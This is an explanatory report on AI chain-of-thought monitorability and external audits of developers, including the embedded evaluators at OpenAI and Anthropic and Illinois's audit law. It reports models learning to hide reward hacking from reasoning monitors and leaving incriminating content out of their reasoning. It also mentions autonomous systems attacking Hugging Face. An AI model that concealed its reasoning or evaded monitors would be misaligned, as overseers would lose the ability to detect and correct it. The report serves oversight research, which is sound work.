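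An auditor who tracked only the language of the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. To notice the decline, the auditor would have needed a way to recognise hacks from the solutions.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But both were single runs, and the affected one was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to a full-scale run.

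*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still penalise a shortcut it detects in the model's actions or answer. In the small example, taking the shortcut would then bring no benefit, whether or not the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

### The same mistake at OpenAI and Anthropic

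OpenAI had a similar rule and also broke it by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. An automated system later found the error. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect what the model is doing) but could not rule out effects harder to measure.

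Part of the evidence was a score defined in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* as the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches multiplied by the share of acceptable behaviour it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of acceptable behaviour scores 0.72. The score stayed fairly steady during the affected training.

A score can stay steady even when a model stops mentioning something rare. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical model that mentions a desire for power in one in 1,000 of the affected training examples. If the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to leave out such remarks and otherwise reason as before. The score would not change, but an auditor would have lost the best evidence of a dangerous motive. The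 reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought it unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, that training had suppressed such evidence. However, the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that a separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have fixed its procedures after discovering that one. These errors do not prove that Opus 4.6 learned to hide anything, but they make a second source of evidence more valuable, such as the internal readings Anthropic used to look for thoughts the model had not written down.

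### Measurements from 2026

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) identifies three ways a model's written reasoning can fail as evidence. The reasoning may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. Recent measurements suggest that missing information is the most pressing problem.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described the reasoning of current models as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which OpenAI found reassuring because a model without that control will have trouble hiding things from a monitor. However, Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google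 released it because the test for it did not yet exist.

By December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had concluded from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can solve such problems without written working has less need to write down the steps an auditor would want to read.

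AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

Both tests measure what a model could leave out of its reasoning, but OpenAI's own report on Astra comes closer to measuring what Astra does leave out. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the report as saying that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. An auditor may therefore learn less from the reasoning even if it is as easy to read as before.

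### Choices that reduce the evidence by accident

Some of this decline comes from ordinary efforts to build better models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning. Models could do more without written reasoning when they had lower perplexity, meaning they were better at predicting text in the first stage of training, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

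| Development choice | Usual reason for it | Possible effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction of text | A more capable model | The model needs fewer written steps |
| A design that repeats its layers | More computation per word | The model can do more steps before writing |
| A penalty for long reasoning | Cheaper, faster answers | The model skips important steps |
| Training on earlier models' output | Plentiful training data | The model gains control over its reasoning or inherits flaws |
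| A grader that sees the reasoning | Better behaviour | The model stops mentioning bad behaviour |

The second row may already apply to a leading model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that Astra has such a design, known as a looped transformer. draganover calls on all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to what their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

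A rule like Google's covers only the last row. A team could follow it perfectly and still lose much of the evidence, without intending to, by changing the model's design or cutting the cost of its answers. A team that measured only ability and cost would not notice. The surest way to prevent this is to make monitorability a stated project requirement, with tests that a model has to pass.

Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to continue training or release a model. If a score dropped during training, the team might go back to an earlier version of the model. If the team chose a design that reasons without text, it would document why. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its score, so other developers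 can run the same tests. The Redwood review suggests also testing for rare disclosures, which a single overall score can miss.

Korbak and colleagues did not want developers to preserve the current form of reasoning at any price, since training that shapes how a model reasons might turn out to make it much safer. One experiment supports leaving room for this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), two of the researchers behind *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which can be written as

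$$I(C;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C)$$

X is the prompt, C the reasoning, Y the output, and H the reader's remaining uncertainty. If the prompt alone leaves an even chance that the answer will be unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning always leaves the reader 95% sure one way or the other, the uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits, so the reasoning provides about 0.71 bits of information.

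This method does train the model on its reasoning, which seems risky given the Gemini case. But the reward does not depend on how good the reasoning sounds, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. They do not yet know how well the gains would hold up under further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. A sensible requirement would therefore specify what an auditor must be able to learn from the reasoning and let developers choose how to achieve it.

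*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it, and identifies no promising replacement. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) maintain that developers must not make models more capable by making them less scrutable. If better models need to write less, applying this requirement strictly could mean delaying a more capable model until its developer had found another way for people to check what it was doing.

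## Outside auditors at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the laws that call for them

Outsiders cannot normally read the raw chain of thought of OpenAI's models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes the terms the laboratory had to negotiate to see this text. An auditor also needs the developer's permission to see a closed model's activations, training data or internal test results. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began giving some outsiders more of this access, and Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest developers.

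### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to a model and argues that audits based only on the model's answers can miss serious faults and give the public false reassurance.

| Access | What the auditor gets | One thing it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Running a set of test questions |
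| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Using the probabilities to guide a search for harmful prompts |
| De facto white-box | Any internal analysis, run on the developer's computers | Fine-tuning the model (training it a little more) to see what it can still do |
| White-box | The weights and everything computed from them | Copying the model and studying it elsewhere |
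| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing a fault to the training data |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the others. Even an auditor who holds all the weights can't read the training data from them.

One objection to black-box audits is that the auditor cannot test the parts of a system separately. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The auditor sees the same refusal either way, but a filter would not help if someone stole the model and ran it without one. A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

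Deeper access lets an auditor look for abilities that the model has stopped showing. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who fine-tunes a model this way will learn whether a dangerous ability is still there and how easily it comes back.

Internal evidence might also help auditors rule out a fault. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only add more examples in which it doesn't. Casper and colleagues would count it as stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal. But a capable model's internal states will usually reflect what a user has just said, so few audits are likely to find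 such evidence.

Later results weaken the case for reading activations more than they weaken the rest of the argument. AuditBench's best tools needed only black-box access, and CHIVE found no benefit from three tools that read activations. Neither experiment tested fine-tuning or outside-the-box access. When Anthropic investigated Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, the strongest evidence came from searching the training data, which an outsider could not have done without permission.

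### Security, secrecy and cost

Developers have reasons to refuse. A leaked model could help criminals or competitors, and an auditor's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, had two security incidents in the spring of 2026. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that no one obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considers both near misses.

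Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable to common existing practices. A developer can run the auditor's experiments on its own computers, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for open models. The developer also needs a way to object to requests that might reveal the weights, and someone has to settle those objections.

Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts can bind them to secrecy. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater threat to trade secrets than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to recruit employees.

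*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) asks only that every audit include at least black-box access. Black-box tests are a good place to begin because they avoid some of the risks of deeper access and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

On-site audits also take up the time of scarce experts. METR's first high-access assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year's work for one person, and most of it went to one question.

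### Two arrangements from autumn 2026

Both companies' schemes began with promises made in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators in an essay quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". His promise followed the disclosure that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

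Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to explain why outside testers need to work inside the company. Until recently, these testers often examined a nearly finished model shortly before its release. The attack arose much earlier in development, so no such test could have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't judge from the model alone.

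Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table sets out the main terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Models, data and records chosen for each assessment |
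| For how long | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redactions and delays | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions and for delays before publication |
| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
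| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially | Assessors are subject to conflict disclosures and cool-off periods |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools, and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) relays these terms from Anthropic's announcement.

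OpenAI's assessors work under tighter conditions. Transluce's six-week assessment starts in early December and covers a handful of models, some internal alignment tests, and transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. The board's safety committee will receive the unredacted report.

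Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI. They must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, NPR reports. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

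Transluce and METR avoid one conflict of interest by refusing payment. Transluce takes only computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, and METR took free tokens from Anthropic for its first assessment. However, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from a financial audit.

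Gyges also argues, correctly, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has there. Anthropic compares the scheme to the way regulators place resident examiners in large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. METR's power is mostly its ability to publish, so removing it would embarrass Anthropic, but it would not be unlawful.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR used that power in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

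METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could check much less of the reasoning than METR could. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

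For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so earlier terms may have applied. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see which evidence METR could not discuss, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

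The assessment drew on about fifteen interviews with staff and on internal data about benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. None of this outside-the-box evidence required an explanation of what happens inside a model. Interpretability tools would have been little help, because the question was about the pace of a company's research.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI's models

Model internals are the main subject of only one of the four assessments at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of each:

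- **Apollo Research** will test four claims, among them that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the access agreed.
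- **Transluce** will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.
- **Goodfire** will place interpretability researchers at the company and analyse model internals with its own software, to help monitor training runs, debug them and align the models.

Goodfire's earlier research suggests how this could work. Its researchers might run their reward-hacking probe on the same tasks at successive checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. If the average score jumped between the fourth and fifth checkpoints while ordinary tests showed no change, the researchers would know which part of the training to investigate. They could look for the examples responsible, as they did with Olmo's preference data, and OpenAI could remove those examples and resume training from the fourth checkpoint.

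A check during training lets the developer fix the cause of a problem more easily than a check just before release. It would also be a harder test of interpretability tools than planted quirks are, provided that Goodfire can publish the failures as well as the successes.

It is less clear whether this counts as an audit. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's task is closer to an independent assessment against a stated standard, because Apollo has four claims to confirm or reject.

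Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent. Still, a company has a financial reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer of that size, even if its researchers never think about the price.

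### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Critics say OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked.

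OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, describes the access as deep and says it includes some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

The critics are right about the pledge, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But the programme may grow, because Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and does not mention Altman's earlier promise.

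### What Illinois and the White House require

The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As summarized, the pledge does not specify what an auditor should examine, and it does not require explanations or access to internals, so OpenAI's narrow assessments and Anthropic's employee-like access could both satisfy it.

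Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires outside audits of large AI developers. The Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (Cooley, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each of these large developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

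Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, notes that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Violations of the Act carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent audit requirement in either.

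The main standard for the Illinois audit is a document that the developer writes. According to MS Law Group, each company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and the auditor must evaluate whether the company follows the framework, whether its controls work and whether there are material gaps. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as calling for "an independent audit of compliance", which doesn't by its wording require anyone to explain a model or open its internals.

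The framework could still create a need for internal evidence. If a developer promised to monitor activations for signs of deception, an auditor would have to check whether the monitor existed and worked, whereas the auditor could use test records to check a promise only to run a set of tests before release. A cautious developer might therefore promise less. The auditor's duty to look for material gaps limits how far a developer can do this, but the limit depends on how strictly auditors and the Illinois attorney general, who enforces the Act, interpret "material".

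### What an audit standard would have to specify

A more exact standard could give researchers a target. For example, a standard for Apollo's claim that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would need a minimum detection rate. If that rate were 95%, an auditor could test the monitor on 59 planted cases and pass it only if it caught them all. A monitor whose true detection rate on such cases was below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

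The standard would also have to specify who writes the test cases, since a developer could train its monitor on cases it had already seen. It would need a limit on false alarms, because a monitor could catch every case by flagging everything. It would also need to specify how the planted behaviour is put into the model, because *The Model Organism Lottery* found that this substantially affects the results. These are research problems, and a company that had to pass such a test would have a commercial reason to fund work on them.

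Casper and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers outside the companies struggle to improve audit methods without access, and the lack of open research on these methods reinforces the view that greater transparency would bring little benefit. A legal right of access could break this cycle even if the first audits were poor.

Conditions of access are easier to standardise. Transluce will document its terms at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

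Under SB 315 the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor with no shares in the company may still want its contract renewed. METR and Transluce avoid this conflict of interest by taking no fees, but donations probably couldn't fund a thorough audit of every large developer each year. Illinois could instead have charged developers a levy and appointed the auditors itself. Developers would then have had no choice of auditor, but the state would have needed an office with enough expertise to choose well.

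A badly written requirement could produce documents instead of research. Banks have some experience of this risk, since a validator can confirm that a model's documentation exists without challenging the model. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can be worse than none, because they increase unjustified trust and let developers look responsible without investing in safety.

METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report found flaws that an auditor would have missed by checking only that the report and its supporting survey existed. In the report, issued in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found that the report's own evidence did not support the claim. The report relied on a small staff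 survey with questions that were too coarse, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no".

Similarly, a developer could meet a rule that it must "explain" its models with a few pages of fluent text, perhaps written by the model itself. To prevent this, the rule could require each explanation to predict how the model will respond to changes that the auditor chooses afterwards, as CHIVE's test questions do. Failed predictions would then count against the developer.
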